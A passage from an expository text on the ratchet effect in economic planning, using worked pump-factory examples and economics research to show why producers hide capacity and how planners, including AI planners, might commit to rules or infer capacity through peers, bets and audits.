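The mixed range exists because a capable factory gains more by hiding when few others do. If all capable factories hide, half the factories making 50 pumps are capable, so the planner cuts the second-year bonus to about $94, which reduces the rent for hiding. If all the others reveal themselves, the planner treats any factory with low output as weak and offers the full $100. At a first-year bonus of $130, a capable factory would rather reveal itself when the others hide, and hide when they reveal themselves. The two choices are equally good when about three in four capable factories reveal themselves.

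A planner shouldn't necessarily pay for full revelation. At a bonus of $134, the last pump takes $134 of effort but is worth only $100 to the planner. In this example, the planner does best with a first-year bonus of about $128, which gets slightly more than half of the capable factories to reveal themselves. Freixas and colleagues showed that when a higher bonus makes hiding more costly, as it does here, the best first-year bonus is never below the bonus that would be best if there were only one year. That single-year bonus is $94 here, and the planner pays more than that in the first year to learn more about which factories are capable.

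They also found that a planner may do best to shut out weak factories for a year, even if it would have kept them in a one-year plan. In the example, raising the quota from 25 pumps to 27.5 is enough, because a weak factory would then lose $250 by operating and so stays idle. A capable factory can now pass for a weak one only by standing idle too. That earns it nothing this year and $2,500 next year, which it values at $2,250 today. It earns the same $2,250 by making 100 pumps now, so the ordinary $100 bonus is enough to make it reveal its capacity. The planner loses 50 pumps from every weak factory, which in this case outweighs the value of the information. Shutting out weak factories would look better if they were rare.

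### Why similar producers are harder to tell apart

In this model, small differences in capacity are harder for the planner to uncover than large ones. The weak factory in each row below makes 50 pumps at a bonus of $100.

| Capable factory's output at a $100 bonus | Cost of hiding in year 1 | Value now of next year's rent | First-year bonus for full revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pumps (H = 2) | $1,250 | $2,250 | $134 |
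| 75 pumps (H = 1.5) | $417 | $1,125 | $164 |
| 60 pumps (H = 1.2) | $83 | $450 | $232 |

From the top row to the middle one, the productivity gap and next year's rent both halve, but the loss from hiding falls to a third. A factory that could make 60 pumps loses little by making 50, because the other ten were barely worth the effort. It still gets an easier quota for the whole of its output next year.

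The information is also worth less when factories are alike, because a planner that treats them all as weak makes only a small error. Freixas and colleagues concluded that the planner should then usually accept pooling. If it does, it should set the first-year bonus above the shadow price. Capable factories posing as weak can produce the weak factory's output cheaply, so the planner gains by raising that output.

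### A whole range of abilities

Laffont and Tirole (1988) replaced the two kinds of producer with a continuous range in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*. They used their model of the government contractor with a hidden inherent cost to prove that no first-period payment scheme, however generous, gets every firm to reveal that cost.

The pump factory example shows most of the reason. A factory that is 1% more productive than a weak one loses about 25 cents by copying it and gains $22.50 the next year. As the difference in productivity gets smaller, the loss shrinks faster than the gain. If efficiency varies continuously across firms, every firm except the least efficient has a slightly less efficient one it could profitably imitate.

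The government could try to stop this by paying much more to firms with lower costs, so that a firm would lose a lot of money by overstating its costs even slightly. But then a less efficient firm would want to imitate a more efficient one. It could work very hard for one period, collect the higher payment, and avoid any later loss by quitting when the government offered terms that only the more efficient firm could meet. Laffont and Tirole showed that payments steep enough to deter efficient firms from hiding their capacity always give less efficient firms a reason to imitate them.

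With a large but finite number of types, full separation may be possible, but as the types get closer together, it requires firms to produce at costs that run towards plus or minus infinity. Laffont and Tirole found that when the range of abilities is small, the government can hardly do better than to give nearly every firm the same cost target. Their proof doesn't rule out some very complicated arrangements, but even in those, very different firms produce at the same cost.

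Such a shared target doesn't necessarily reduce overall effort. In one case worked out in full, average effort in the first period was the same as if the government could commit itself. But the wrong firms were making the effort. The least efficient firms worked harder than they should have even under full information, while the most efficient held back until the second period.

Sorting firms into a few broad bands is still possible. Laffont and Tirole showed that if the burden of effort rises with its square, any two cost levels in such an arrangement must differ by at least the discount factor times the saving a firm would make under full information. If a firm with an inherent cost of 90 would save 20 under full information, and the discount factor is 0.9, the levels must be at least 18 apart. The government could have firms producing at 70 and 88, but not at 70 and 80. A planner that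 grades its producers on a fine scale and adjusts their terms to the grade should therefore not expect the grades to reveal much about their capacity.

A designer who sees supposedly capable and weak producers deliver the same amount can't assume that a ratchet is the cause. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) describes a setting in which pooling is the best outcome even for a principal who can commit, because only the agent knows whether and when useful information has arrived. The producers may also be equally capable. Direct signs of concealment are stronger evidence, as in an anecdote Laffont and Tirole repeat about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

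### Taking the money and leaving

A planner might compensate a capable producer at the start for the rent it will lose later, but over a long relationship this payment has to be very large. Suppose the planner offers two jobs, 50 pumps a year for $2,500 or 100 pumps for a higher payment. A capable factory that takes the smaller job every year has a surplus of $1,250 a year, which is worth $12,500 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the planner will take the factory's whole surplus after it reveals its capacity, the first-year payment for 100 pumps must cover that $12,500 plus $5,000 for the factory's effort, or at least $17,500.

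A weak factory would need effort worth $10,000 to make 100 pumps, so it can take the $17,500, keep a surplus of $7,500, and leave at the end of the year. To deter it from taking the larger job, the planner would have to pay no more than $10,000, which isn't enough for the capable factory. The planner could instead ask for more pumps, since extra pumps take a weak factory more effort than a capable one. But it would have to ask for about 158, and even a capable factory can make only 100.

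Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, modelled this problem with a firm that employs one worker, possibly forever, on one-period contracts. They call the weak worker's move the "take the money and run" strategy. If the discount factor, which measures patience, is above 1/(1 + q), the firm cannot find a pair of contracts that separates the two kinds of worker and keeps both. Here q is the output the firm ideally wants from a weak worker, as a fraction of the most that anyone can produce. If q is one half, the cut-off is two-thirds, so a worker who values next period at 90% of this one is well above it.

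When patience is below some lower threshold, the firm can find out who is capable in a limited number of periods. Each period it offers two contracts, and capable workers switch at random to the more demanding one until they have all revealed themselves. Information also comes out gradually in the earlier two-period models. Gerardi and Maestri showed that gradual revelation no longer happens when the relationship is long and both parties are very patient. The firm then either offers everyone the weak worker's contract for ever and learns nothing, or offers only the capable worker's contract from the start, and the weak worker leaves.

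The firm's choice between the weak worker's contract and the capable worker's contract depends on the share of workers who are capable. Suppose the firm makes a profit of 40 on a weak worker and 100 on a capable one when it pays each just enough to stay. If it offers the weak worker's contract, it makes 40 on everyone, because a capable worker on that contract does the same job for the same pay. If it offers the capable worker's contract, weak workers leave and it makes 100 on each worker who stays. The weak worker's contract is therefore more profitable when fewer than 40% of workers are capable. A firm that could commit to its future terms would drop weak workers in fewer cases.

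Paying the reward in instalments would stop weak workers from taking it and leaving. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) find that the best contracts for a firm with many workers spread the reward over several periods. But a capable worker will accept instalments only if the firm has a reason to keep paying them, so this solution depends on some form of commitment.

### When a ratchet doesn't reduce output

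Some economists who modelled Soviet bonuses in more detail disputed that the ratchet always holds output down. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, studied the standard Soviet scheme and found that managers sometimes do best by producing at full capacity, although the ratchet typically prevents this. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, modelled a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and more for exceeding it. They also found that managers understate capacity only under certain conditions.

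Whether a producer hides its capacity can depend partly on how much that capacity grows. Suppose A's manager gets $1,000 for reaching the target and $20 for each pump above it, and the planner sets each year's target 5% above the previous year's output. This year's target is 90 pumps, and A can make 100 without special effort.

If A's capacity stays at 100, a manager who makes 100 pumps this year faces a target of 105 next year and misses that year's bonus. A manager who makes 95 faces a target just below 100 and collects the fixed bonus again. With the second year's bonus weighted at 0.9, making 95 earns about $2,000 over the two years and making 100 earns $1,200. But if new machines raise A's capacity to 106 next year, the manager can reach either target, and making all 100 pumps now is better by $5.50.

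The margin is narrow because each of the last five pumps earns $20 now and costs $18.90 next year. Effort worth more than $1.10 a pump would be enough to make the manager hold back. The fixed bonus explains the larger losses in the first case. A manager can produce freely without risking that bonus only if capacity grows at least as fast as the planner's automatic increase, and otherwise has to ration good results.

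A target that is already out of reach has the opposite effect. If A's target this year is 105, the manager gets nothing for making 100 pumps and faces 105 again next year. Making only 70 would lower next year's target to 73.5 and raise next year's bonus to $1,530. Weitzman warned in 1976 that the ratchet could tempt enterprises with overambitious targets to fail badly. An AI planner that treats every shortfall as a sign of low capacity would reward such failures.

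Bain and colleagues also showed that a planner can use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity is growing. This is plausible even if every manager hides some capacity. A manager who wants to meet every target has to let output rise at a pace the factory can sustain, so output growth can indicate how fast capacity is growing even when the level of output doesn't reveal total capacity.

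### Judging a particular case

Managers who expect to move on soon lose less from a harder target because their successors inherit it. Under the fixed formula with u at one half, a manager who leaves in December keeps the full $100 for an extra pump, while one who stays for just one more year keeps $55. In the two-year model, a capable factory that could make 100 pumps reveals its capacity at the ordinary $100 bonus if it values next year at no more than half as much as this year. For the factory that could make 60, the threshold is a sixth.

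Whether a capable producer hides its capacity also depends on the planner's patience. Laffont and Tirole point out that an administration that expects to lose office has little reason to pay now for information its successor will use, which makes pooling more likely. A short-sighted planner can also face early underperformance that has nothing to do with hidden capacity. In an example from Novikov, the planner already knows what the producer can do, but the more farsighted producer departs from an early plan to change later ones, and both end up better off.

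How often the planner updates can matter more than how much it adds each time. An interest rate of 10% a year is about 0.8% a month. If an AI planner adds half of any surplus to the target every month instead of every year, less than $2 of a $100 bonus is left. To leave the manager a sixth of the bonus, as yearly updating does, it could add only about 4% of the surplus each month. Frequent revision also makes producers more patient from one contract to the next. Someone who values next year at 0.9 of this year values next month at 0.99 of this month, which is far above the cut-off in Gerardi and Maestri's example.

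Small differences in ability encourage producers to hide capacity, but only if the differences last. If a sales team gets a new territory every quarter, with prospects unrelated to the last one's, the planner learns nothing from a good quarter that it could use against the team. Laffont and Tirole examined a firm whose efficiency changes slightly between periods and found that full separation was still worse for the government than a common target.

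Freedom to leave can encourage or discourage candour. It lets a weak producer take a high first payment and go, which makes it harder to reward candour in advance. Gerardi and Maestri also considered a worker who can turn down an offer and still come back the next period. In their main model a refusal ends the relationship, but this worker can hold out for better terms. Many outcomes then become possible, including one in which the firm does almost as well as if it could commit itself.

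A capable producer with other offers has a reason to show its capacity. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with a manager in a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. The manager's pay depends on how competing employers judge past results, so the manager tries to look as capable as possible. A department that reports to its company's only planner usually has no other employer competing for it and cannot quit, so good results bring it a harder target without a better offer.

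## Binding the planner not to exploit what it learns

A capable producer with no alternative to working for the planner will reveal its capacity only if it believes the planner won't use good results against it. Being able to bind itself to this never hurts the planner and can help it considerably.

In the two-year pump example, half the factories are capable, and the planner's payoff is the value of the pumps minus the factories' effort and the cost of raising the money it pays them. Without commitment, its best plan starts with a bonus of about $128 and yields about $7,950 per factory over the two years. If it could commit to the same quota and a $94 bonus in both years, it would get about $8,350. Capable factories would then work at their full pace from the start, since doing so would no longer leave them worse off later. But by the second year the planner would know which factories were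 capable, and could gain about $570 from each of them by setting new terms.

Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the planner wants to abandon it once others have acted on it. As Novikov notes, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won the 2004 Nobel prize in economics partly for studying this problem in government policy.

A planner can commit itself and still revise its targets, as long as it chooses the revision rule before it sees the results. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by Bengt Holmström that a revision rule announced in advance generally beats a scheme that never changes, despite the ratchet effect.

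Even so, planners rarely bind themselves, partly because successors may not keep the promise and long plans take a lot of work to write. Freixas and colleagues add that the planner keeps learning things besides output, such as how hard people work or what a pump is now worth, and a full promise would have to specify how each discovery will change the terms. If producers can't see the new information, the promise must also give the planner no reason to lie about it. Otherwise, a planner that has promised to raise A's target only when demand rises could falsely announce that demand has risen.

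### Fixed terms, slow updates and other factories' results

The simplest device is to fix a target for several years. Suppose the planner pays $100 for each pump above a five-year target, and A's manager could find a way to make ten more pumps a year through a one-time effort that the manager values at $2,500. An improvement made at the start of the term earns the manager $5,000 by the end of it. With two years left it would earn only $2,000, so the manager waits for the next term, and the planner goes without the extra pumps until then. Under a fixed target, the planner also keeps rewarding luck, such as better steel, and punishing a factory whose best machine has burned down. The planner could reopen targets after large shocks, but each exception also gives it a way out of its promise.

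A planner can instead let targets follow results slowly. Under Weitzman's formula, with interest at 10%, the manager keeps three times as much of the bonus for an extra pump if the planner adds a tenth of the surplus to the target each year instead of half. But the target then stays out of date for longer. If A's output jumps by 20 pumps and stays there, the slower target has risen by only 8 pumps after five years. The planner eventually pays $20,000 in bonuses for the jump, compared with $4,000 under the faster rule.

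The planner could also cap the yearly increase in the target. If it adds half of the surplus but never more than two pumps a year, the fifth surplus pump and any after it have no effect on next year's target, so the manager keeps the full bonus for them. Managers close to their targets still lose by doing slightly better. An AI planner needs a cap on the whole year's increase, because a limit of two pumps on each weekly update would allow an increase of 104 over the year.

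The planner could also set A's target from the results of similar factories, so that A's own extra pumps don't raise it. But then a factory with a newer building earns a bonus every year because of the building, while one on a bad site misses its target however hard its people work. If the planner uses each factory's own past results to correct for these differences, the ratchet effect returns.

### Moving managers, outside offers and missing records

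A manager who will move to another factory in December needn't fear next year's target, but also has little reason to keep the machines in good condition and may skip maintenance to raise this year's output. Rotation also works better when the planner is trying to learn about the manager than when the hidden capacity belongs to the factory, because the planner keeps what it has learned about the factory after the manager leaves.

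Outside job offers can protect a producer that reveals its capacity. Ekmekci and colleagues cite a 1992 finding by Yoshitsugu Kanemoto and Bentley MacLeod that competition for "second-hand" workers can help firms with their commitment problem. In the two-year example, a capable factory offered a $100 bonus gets $2,500 by revealing its capacity and $3,500 by hiding it. The factory would do better to reveal its capacity if that also brought an offer from another buyer that would leave it a surplus of more than $1,111 in the second year. Other buyers have to be able to see the results, so the planner must publish them or let producers take their records with them. The planner then has to match outside offers or lose some of its best producers.

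The planner can also decide not to keep individual records. Suppose it pays each of ten factories its bonus, records only their total output, and raises all ten targets by half of the average surplus. An extra pump from A raises A's later targets by a tenth as much as before, so A's manager keeps about $92 of a $100 bonus instead of $17. But the other nine managers lose about $75 between them, which gives them a reason to press A's manager to slow down. The planner also can't tell which factory needs help or which could take on a difficult order.

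Governments seem to accept a similar limit on how they use information. Freixas and colleagues point out that tax authorities learn about people's abilities over time and could in principle use what they learn to design a tax schedule for each person. They do not explain why governments generally don't do this. One plausible reason is that people would hide their abilities if every good year raised their future tax rates.

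### How other producers can enforce a promise

A planner that deals with many producers has more to lose by cheating one of them. Ekmekci and colleagues modelled this in March 2025 with a firm that employs a very large number of capable and weak workers indefinitely. The firm can bind itself only to the current period's contract. In each period, any worker can declare that they are capable, and the firm promises a series of better contracts to those who do. Everyone else gets a contract suited to weak workers. If the firm breaks a promise to any worker, all the others see it, and nobody declares that they are capable from then on.

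Suppose the workers are pump factories, each pump is worth $100 to the planner, and the ordinary contract pays $2,500 for 50 pumps. As before, a capable factory will declare itself capable only if it gets a surplus worth at least $12,500, at a discount factor of 0.9. The planner would like to pay the whole reward at once, since it can't be tempted to withhold money it has already paid. But it can't pay more than $10,000 a year for 100 pumps without attracting weak factories that would take the money and leave, so it has to spread the reward over three years.

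| Year after declaring | Pumps | Payment | Factory's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $8,704 | $3,704 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | $5,000 | $0 |

The best contracts in the model follow the same pattern, with a "reward phase" of at least two periods and then an "exploitation phase" that lasts forever. During the reward phase, the firm asks for more work than would otherwise be efficient. Weak workers find the extra work harder than capable workers do, so the firm can pay more without attracting them. The ordinary contract asks for slightly too little work, which makes it less attractive to capable workers tempted to hide their ability. As capable workers leave that contract, the work it asks for rises towards the efficient level.

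Each year the planner has to decide whether to keep its promises. If ten factories declare every year, keeping its promises for one more year costs it $87,040 in rewards to factories in their second and third years, but ten more factories declare in return. The planner loses $2,500 on each new factory in the first year. If it broke its promises the year after, it would then gain $2,500 a year from that factory forever. Each new declaration is therefore worth $20,000 to the planner, and ten are worth $200,000, so it does better to wait before breaking its promises. If only four factories were left to declare, their declarations would be worth $80,000, which is less than the rewards, and the planner would break its promises now.

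Capable factories therefore have to declare themselves gradually. If they all declared in the same year, the planner would have nothing more to learn and no reason to pay the later instalments. The factories would foresee this and stay silent. The same would happen with any final group, so there can't be one. A year without declarations would also be a problem, because the planner could stop paying rewards when it began without losing any declarations that year. In the best arrangement, some capable factories declare every year, and all of them do so eventually.

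The firm can't always get workers to reveal themselves. Ekmekci and colleagues proved that when everyone is patient enough, workers reveal themselves if the firm can design a reward phase that costs less than the gain per period from knowing that a worker is capable. Otherwise, the firm learns nothing. The cost of the reward phase is the cost per period of keeping a worker in it, including both the reward and the inefficient extra work, multiplied by a measure of how long the phase lasts.

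The table below applies this test to the example in their paper, in which weak workers have a cost of 3 per unit of output. It sets the gain in the middle row to 100.

| Capable worker's cost per unit | Gain from knowing | Lowest cost of the reward phase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 200 | 113 | All capable workers eventually declare |
| 2 | 100 | 84 | All capable workers eventually declare |
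| 2.5 | 40 | 51 | Nobody declares |

As in the two-year model, the planner finds it hardest to separate producers who are nearly alike.

A planner with a fixed set of producers can't rely on this method. Among twelve permanent depots, one must eventually be the last to declare, so the arrangement unravels and none of them declares. Turnover solves the problem, because new arrivals give the planner more to learn. If newcomers replace departing producers fast enough, producers will declare even when the gain falls short of the cost in the table, because the planner has little time to exploit any of them. An online marketplace with new sellers every month fits the model much better than the depots.

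Producers must also be able to see when the planner breaks a promise to one of them. Ekmekci and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations encourage ties and informal communication between employees. But employees who talk to each other can also agree to hold back, so following this advice may make collusion easier.

Some careers follow the predicted pattern of early rewards that later fade. Companies hire IT contractors at high rates to set up a system, then cut the rates when only maintenance is left. The main cast of *The Simpsons* accepted a large pay cut in 2011. These cases are weak evidence, because maintenance may be easier work, and the cast agreed to the cut to keep the show on air. The model also covers only one kind of scheme, and others might do better.

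### Whether an AI planner can commit better than an office

An AI planner makes long plans easier to write, because software can work out terms for hundreds of factories under thousands of contingencies. Its rule also doesn't change just because an official retires. If the owner publishes the code, producers can calculate how making an extra pump will change next year's target. A log of decisions also lets them check whether the planner followed the rule, which makes it easier for them to respond together if it didn't.

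Publication matters because producers can't rely on a promise without knowing how firmly it binds the planner. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) models a principal who wants high effort but is more tempted to break her word when she gets it. Only she knows how well she can resist. As the title suggests, that ability does her little good if others can't see it. Since producers can't read a promise in the weights of a large neural network, a designer could use AI to forecast demand and read reports, but set how each producer's own results affect its target with a short published formula that producers can check.

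A "smart contract", in which a computer program makes the payments or transfers automatically, could go further. These contracts usually run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts Barter and Contract Law Theory*, quotes the legal scholars Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell as writing that they "make enforcement unavoidable". *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* argues that they can bind parties more strongly than ordinary contracts and courts can.

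Smart contracts may help even if their owner can switch them off. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021) shows this for a seller with one item and one possible buyer. Suppose the buyer values the item at $100 with 80% probability and at $40 otherwise. If the seller could commit to a price, she would hold it at $100 and earn $80 on average. Without commitment, she would cut the price whenever the buyer refused. A buyer who knew this would wait, and if she could change her price quickly, she would end up with little more than $40.

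Now suppose the buyer reports his value to a program that never passes it on to the seller. If he reports $100, he gets the item straight away with probability five-sixths, at a price of $55. If the item doesn't sell straight away, the program sells it at a slow, constant rate for whatever value he reported. The seller can switch the program off at any time and make a new offer, but she then loses the report.

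If the first period passes without a sale, the seller knows only that the chance of a $100 buyer has dropped to 40%. Her best new offer would earn her $40. The program is also worth $40 to her, even with the slow sales, because it will still charge a $100 buyer the full $100. She has no reason to switch it off, and at the start she can expect to earn about $50. According to Brzustowski and colleagues, Doval and Skreta found that one-period contracts bring no such gain.

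A planner could copy this by having a sealed program collect capacity reports and set the targets. If the owner scrapped the program, it would lose the reports. But a planner that sees factory A deliver 100 pumps a year learns A's capacity without opening the program. A sale also reveals the seller's value, but this does no harm because his relationship with the buyer ends with the sale.

Owners also have good reasons to keep the ability to change the code. Brzustowski and colleagues cite a count in which 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised-finance protocols had "admin keys" that let their issuers do this. The issuers may need to fix bugs, respond to new regulations or stop an unlawful transaction. O'Hara (2017), in *Smart Contracts*, recalls a $55 million hack on the Ethereum blockchain platform in 2016, which others eventually thwarted. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017)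 classifies smart contracts as strong or weak by how hard they are to revoke or modify. A planner's contract would be weak in this sense if its owner could change it with a key.

The owner of an AI planner can also retrain or replace it, and the new version is no more bound by the old one's promises than a new official is by a predecessor's. Producers therefore have to trust the owner, whatever the current system has promised. An outside body could hold the key needed to change the planner and agree to use it only in listed emergencies, but producers would then have to trust that body.

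Records make the problem worse because a database can keep last year's figures indefinitely, while officials forget them or retire. A full log that proves the planner kept its commitment also gives its successor every producer's history. The owner might use that history for a purpose it didn't mention when requesting the reports, such as choosing which depots to close. Deleting the log later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from training on it. An auditor could reduce this risk by checking each target against the formula, recording only whether it passed, and deleting the output figures before anyone uses them to train a new system.

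### Honest reports over many years

If producers trust the planner's promises, the planner can get them to report honestly even as the producers' circumstances change. Dynamic mechanism design is the study of how to design rules that achieve this. In their survey of the field, *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) assume throughout that the planner can commit fully, so the theory explains how a planner can use commitment but not how it can make its promises binding.

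*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extended the Clarke version of Groves payments to decisions made over time. Each participant pays for the harm its presence does to the others, now and later. For example, a planner has one machine to give to one of two teams. Team 1 values the machine at $60,000. Team 2 will learn next year whether the machine is worth $100,000 or nothing to it, and the two outcomes are currently equally likely.

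If the planner values next year at 0.9 of this year, waiting is worth 0.9 × (half of $100,000 + half of $60,000) = $72,000. That is more than the $60,000 from giving the machine to Team 1 now, so the planner waits. Without Team 2, Team 1 would have had the machine at once, so Team 2 pays $6,000 for the delay. Without Team 1, Team 2 would have had it at once, with an expected value of $50,000, so Team 1 pays $5,000. Next year, Team 2 pays $60,000 for the machine if it turns out to be useful to them, and otherwise Team 1 gets it free.

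If Team 2 report honestly, they earn an expected $12,000, which is what their presence adds to the total. If they claimed to be certain that the machine was worth $100,000, they would get it now for $60,000 and lose $10,000 on average. If they claimed only a 10% chance of that, Team 1 would get it now and Team 2 would earn nothing.

In 2013, Susan Athey and Ilya Segal designed a version whose payments always add up to zero. Each participant receives the amount by which its latest report changes the others' expected payoffs, and another participant pays that amount. As in the one-period version, some participants may do better by staying out.

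Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka studied a much wider range of long-term relationships in 2014, including those in which the planner wants to keep as much of the gain as possible. In such models, the planner mainly pays for what a producer already knows when it signs the contract. If half of any difference in capacity carries over from one year to the next, a factory that starts with ten more pumps than the planner expected has an advantage of only about one pump after three years. The planner then has little reason to distort its plans for later years to save on information rent. If capacity never changes, the advantage lasts, and the planner has to keep paying the rent every year.

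These mechanisms rely on demanding assumptions about the people who use them. Team 2 must pay $6,000 now for a machine they may never get, and trust the planner to follow the rule next year. They must also trust Team 1 to report honestly. If Team 2 expect Team 1 to claim a value of $100,000 next year whatever the truth, they gain nothing by waiting, and do better to understate their chances today and avoid the payment. Everyone must also agree on how likely each future is, because the planner uses those probabilities to choose the allocation and set the payments.

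Search engines repeatedly sell advertising space to the same companies, but they mostly use separate auctions instead of long-term contracts. Bergemann and Välimäki suggest that this is partly because buyers and sellers have different expectations about the future. They describe a 2017 mechanism by Vahab Mirrokni and colleagues that doesn't require them to agree. Buyers are willing to take part and report honestly whatever happens later, but the seller is guaranteed only a minimum revenue, which may be less than the best mechanism would earn if both sides had the same expectations.

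## Inferring capacity without asking: peers, audits and sensors

If producers don't trust a planner's promises, the planner can try to work out their capacity without asking. Suppose it has unlimited computing power and every figure that factory A has ever recorded. As before, A makes 80 pumps a year, which could be its full capacity or four-fifths of a capacity of 100.

A model trained on A's records could forecast next year's output almost perfectly, but the forecast would be 80 pumps either way. The planner wants to know what A would make on different terms, and people's past behaviour depends on the terms they had at the time. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an airline that uses its sales data to estimate how travellers respond to the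 price of business class. If the airline then changes its rules on free upgrades, some travellers will respond to prices differently, and the old estimate will be wrong.

More data will help only if the two explanations of A's output predict different figures.

| Extra data | If capacity is 80 | If capacity is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of output on the same terms | 80 a year | 80 a year |
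| Steel used | 80 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Hours the machines run | Full shifts | Four-fifths of full shifts, or full shifts at a slower pace |
| Output of an identical factory | 80 | 100, unless that factory is holding back too |
| Test run with an engineer present | A rate of 80 a year | A rate of 100 a year, unless the staff slow the machines |
| Output when extra pumps earn a large bonus | 80 | Up to 100, unless the manager fears a harder target |

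Each pump A makes raises the minimum its capacity could be, but low output doesn't show that A couldn't have made more, no matter how long it continues.

### Comparing a factory with its peers

The cheapest way to separate capacity from effort is to compare similar factories. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each regulated monopoly a price that depends on the costs of other, identical firms. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the saving, because its price stays the same. If the firms act independently, each cuts its costs by the efficient amount. The scheme can allow for differences between firms if the regulator can see them. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, used a very similar method when it paid hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

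Suppose factory C is identical to A, and the planner sets each factory's target equal to the other's output that year. Each manager gains $100 for every pump above the target and loses $100 for every pump below it. As in an earlier example, raising output from 80 pumps to 100 takes effort worth $840 to the manager. The table leaves out basic pay.

| A makes | C makes | A's manager gets | C's manager gets |
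|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −$840 | −$840 |
| 100 | 80 | $1,160 | −$2,000 |
| 80 | 80 | $0 | $0 |

Whatever C does, A's manager does better that year by making 100 pumps, and the same is true for C's manager. The planner can therefore get 200 pumps without knowing what either factory can do. But both managers would be $840 better off if they stopped at 80, and the planner would then see two ordinary factories meeting their targets. If one manager broke this understanding, the other could respond by working at full capacity from then on. That threat is enough to keep both at 80 if they value next year at least 0.58 times as much as this year.

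Shleifer warned about such collusion, and Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested how easily it arises. They paired students for 50 rounds, and each student ran a local monopoly and chose its cost level. The efficient cost was 4, but the two firms would earn the most if both chose 20. Shleifer's rule capped each firm's price at the other firm's cost. A second version capped both prices at the average of the two costs, which gives a firm less reason to economise because the cap rises with its own cost.

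Shleifer's rule did worse than the average in the experiment, though in theory it should have done better. Almost 60% of the choices under his rule were exactly 20, compared with about 25% under the average. The firms and their customers together got 76% of the greatest possible benefit under Shleifer's rule and 88% under the average. Potters and colleagues had expected more collusion under Shleifer's rule because it leaves competing firms so little. A firm in their game would earn 144 points a round by competing under that rule, 353 by competing under the average, and 400 by colluding under either.

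*The effect of industry structure and yardstick design* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2013) reported another experiment that favoured Shleifer's rule. The firms could communicate, and prices were lowest when each firm had a separate yardstick. Collusion was least common when the firms had different market shares. Their *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) found that adding more identical firms may make collusion easier. A planner learns most from comparing similar factories, but such factories can also most easily hold back together.

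An AI planner can compare thousands of factories and adjust for their age, location and machinery. But if they have all learned to hold back under the same planner, the adjusted average will also be too low. The planner would learn more from factories it doesn't control, such as foreign ones, if it could get reliable figures for them.

### Making producers bet on each other

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied how a seller can use information about peers in auctions where what one bidder knows about the object is also a clue to what the others know. They found that under some conditions the seller can add bets to the auction and earn as much on average as if she could see the object's value to every bidder.

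For example, suppose A and B bought machines from the same maker, so if A's turned out well, B's probably did too. If A is capable, there is a 60% chance that B is capable, and if A is weak, the chance is 40%. The planner will find out at the end of the year whether B is capable. If A is capable, it could gain $2,000 by claiming to be weak.

If A's manager reports that A is weak, the planner attaches a bet to the report. The manager receives $4,000 if B turns out to be weak too and pays $6,000 if B turns out to be capable. For an honest manager of a weak factory, the bet's expected value is 0.6 × $4,000 − 0.4 × $6,000 = $0. For a lying manager, it is 0.4 × $4,000 − 0.6 × $6,000 = −$2,000, which cancels the gain from the lie. The planner gets a truthful report and pays no information rent.

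If the factories have less in common, the bets have to be much larger. With chances of 51% and 49% instead of 60% and 40%, the manager would have to win $49,000 or lose $51,000. An honest manager of a weak factory would then have a 49% chance of losing $51,000, under a scheme meant to save the planner $2,000.

The planner also has to know exactly what managers believe. If the manager of a weak factory puts the chance that B is weak at 50% instead of 51%, the larger bet has an expected loss of $1,000, and the manager no longer gains by being honest. *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2025) reports that Crémer and McLean themselves thought economic intuition and informal evidence contradicted their result. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) lists several reasons other economists have found why such schemes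 can fail, including fear of risk, limits on what people can pay, and collusion.

Data can solve part of this problem. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who doesn't know the odds can use a fairly small number of past cases instead. But the bidders must still know the odds and not mind risk, and a planner can't ensure either by collecting more records. Lopomo and colleagues found that the bets still work if the planner is only slightly unsure what people believe. If it is very unsure, it may have to offer everyone the same contract, and the best one may contain no bet.

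A more modest version may be useful. Ollár and Penta show that a planner with partial knowledge of people's beliefs usually still has to pay some information rent, but pays less as it learns more. In the example with chances of 60% and 40%, a bet of $400 against $600 would lower the gain from lying by $200. The planner could then pay a capable factory $1,800 for the truth instead of $2,000, without exposing anyone to a ruinous loss.

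### What an audit has to threaten

An auditor can look for hidden capacity by counting the machines and running them. Townsend began the study of such checks in *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification*, which models people whose income others can learn only by paying to verify it. He used the cost of checking to explain why so many loans are simple debts, where the lender has to investigate only the borrowers who say they can't pay. Similarly, if reporting more capacity brings a harder target, a planner doesn't need to audit a factory that reports the highest capacity it could have, because no factory gains by exaggerating.

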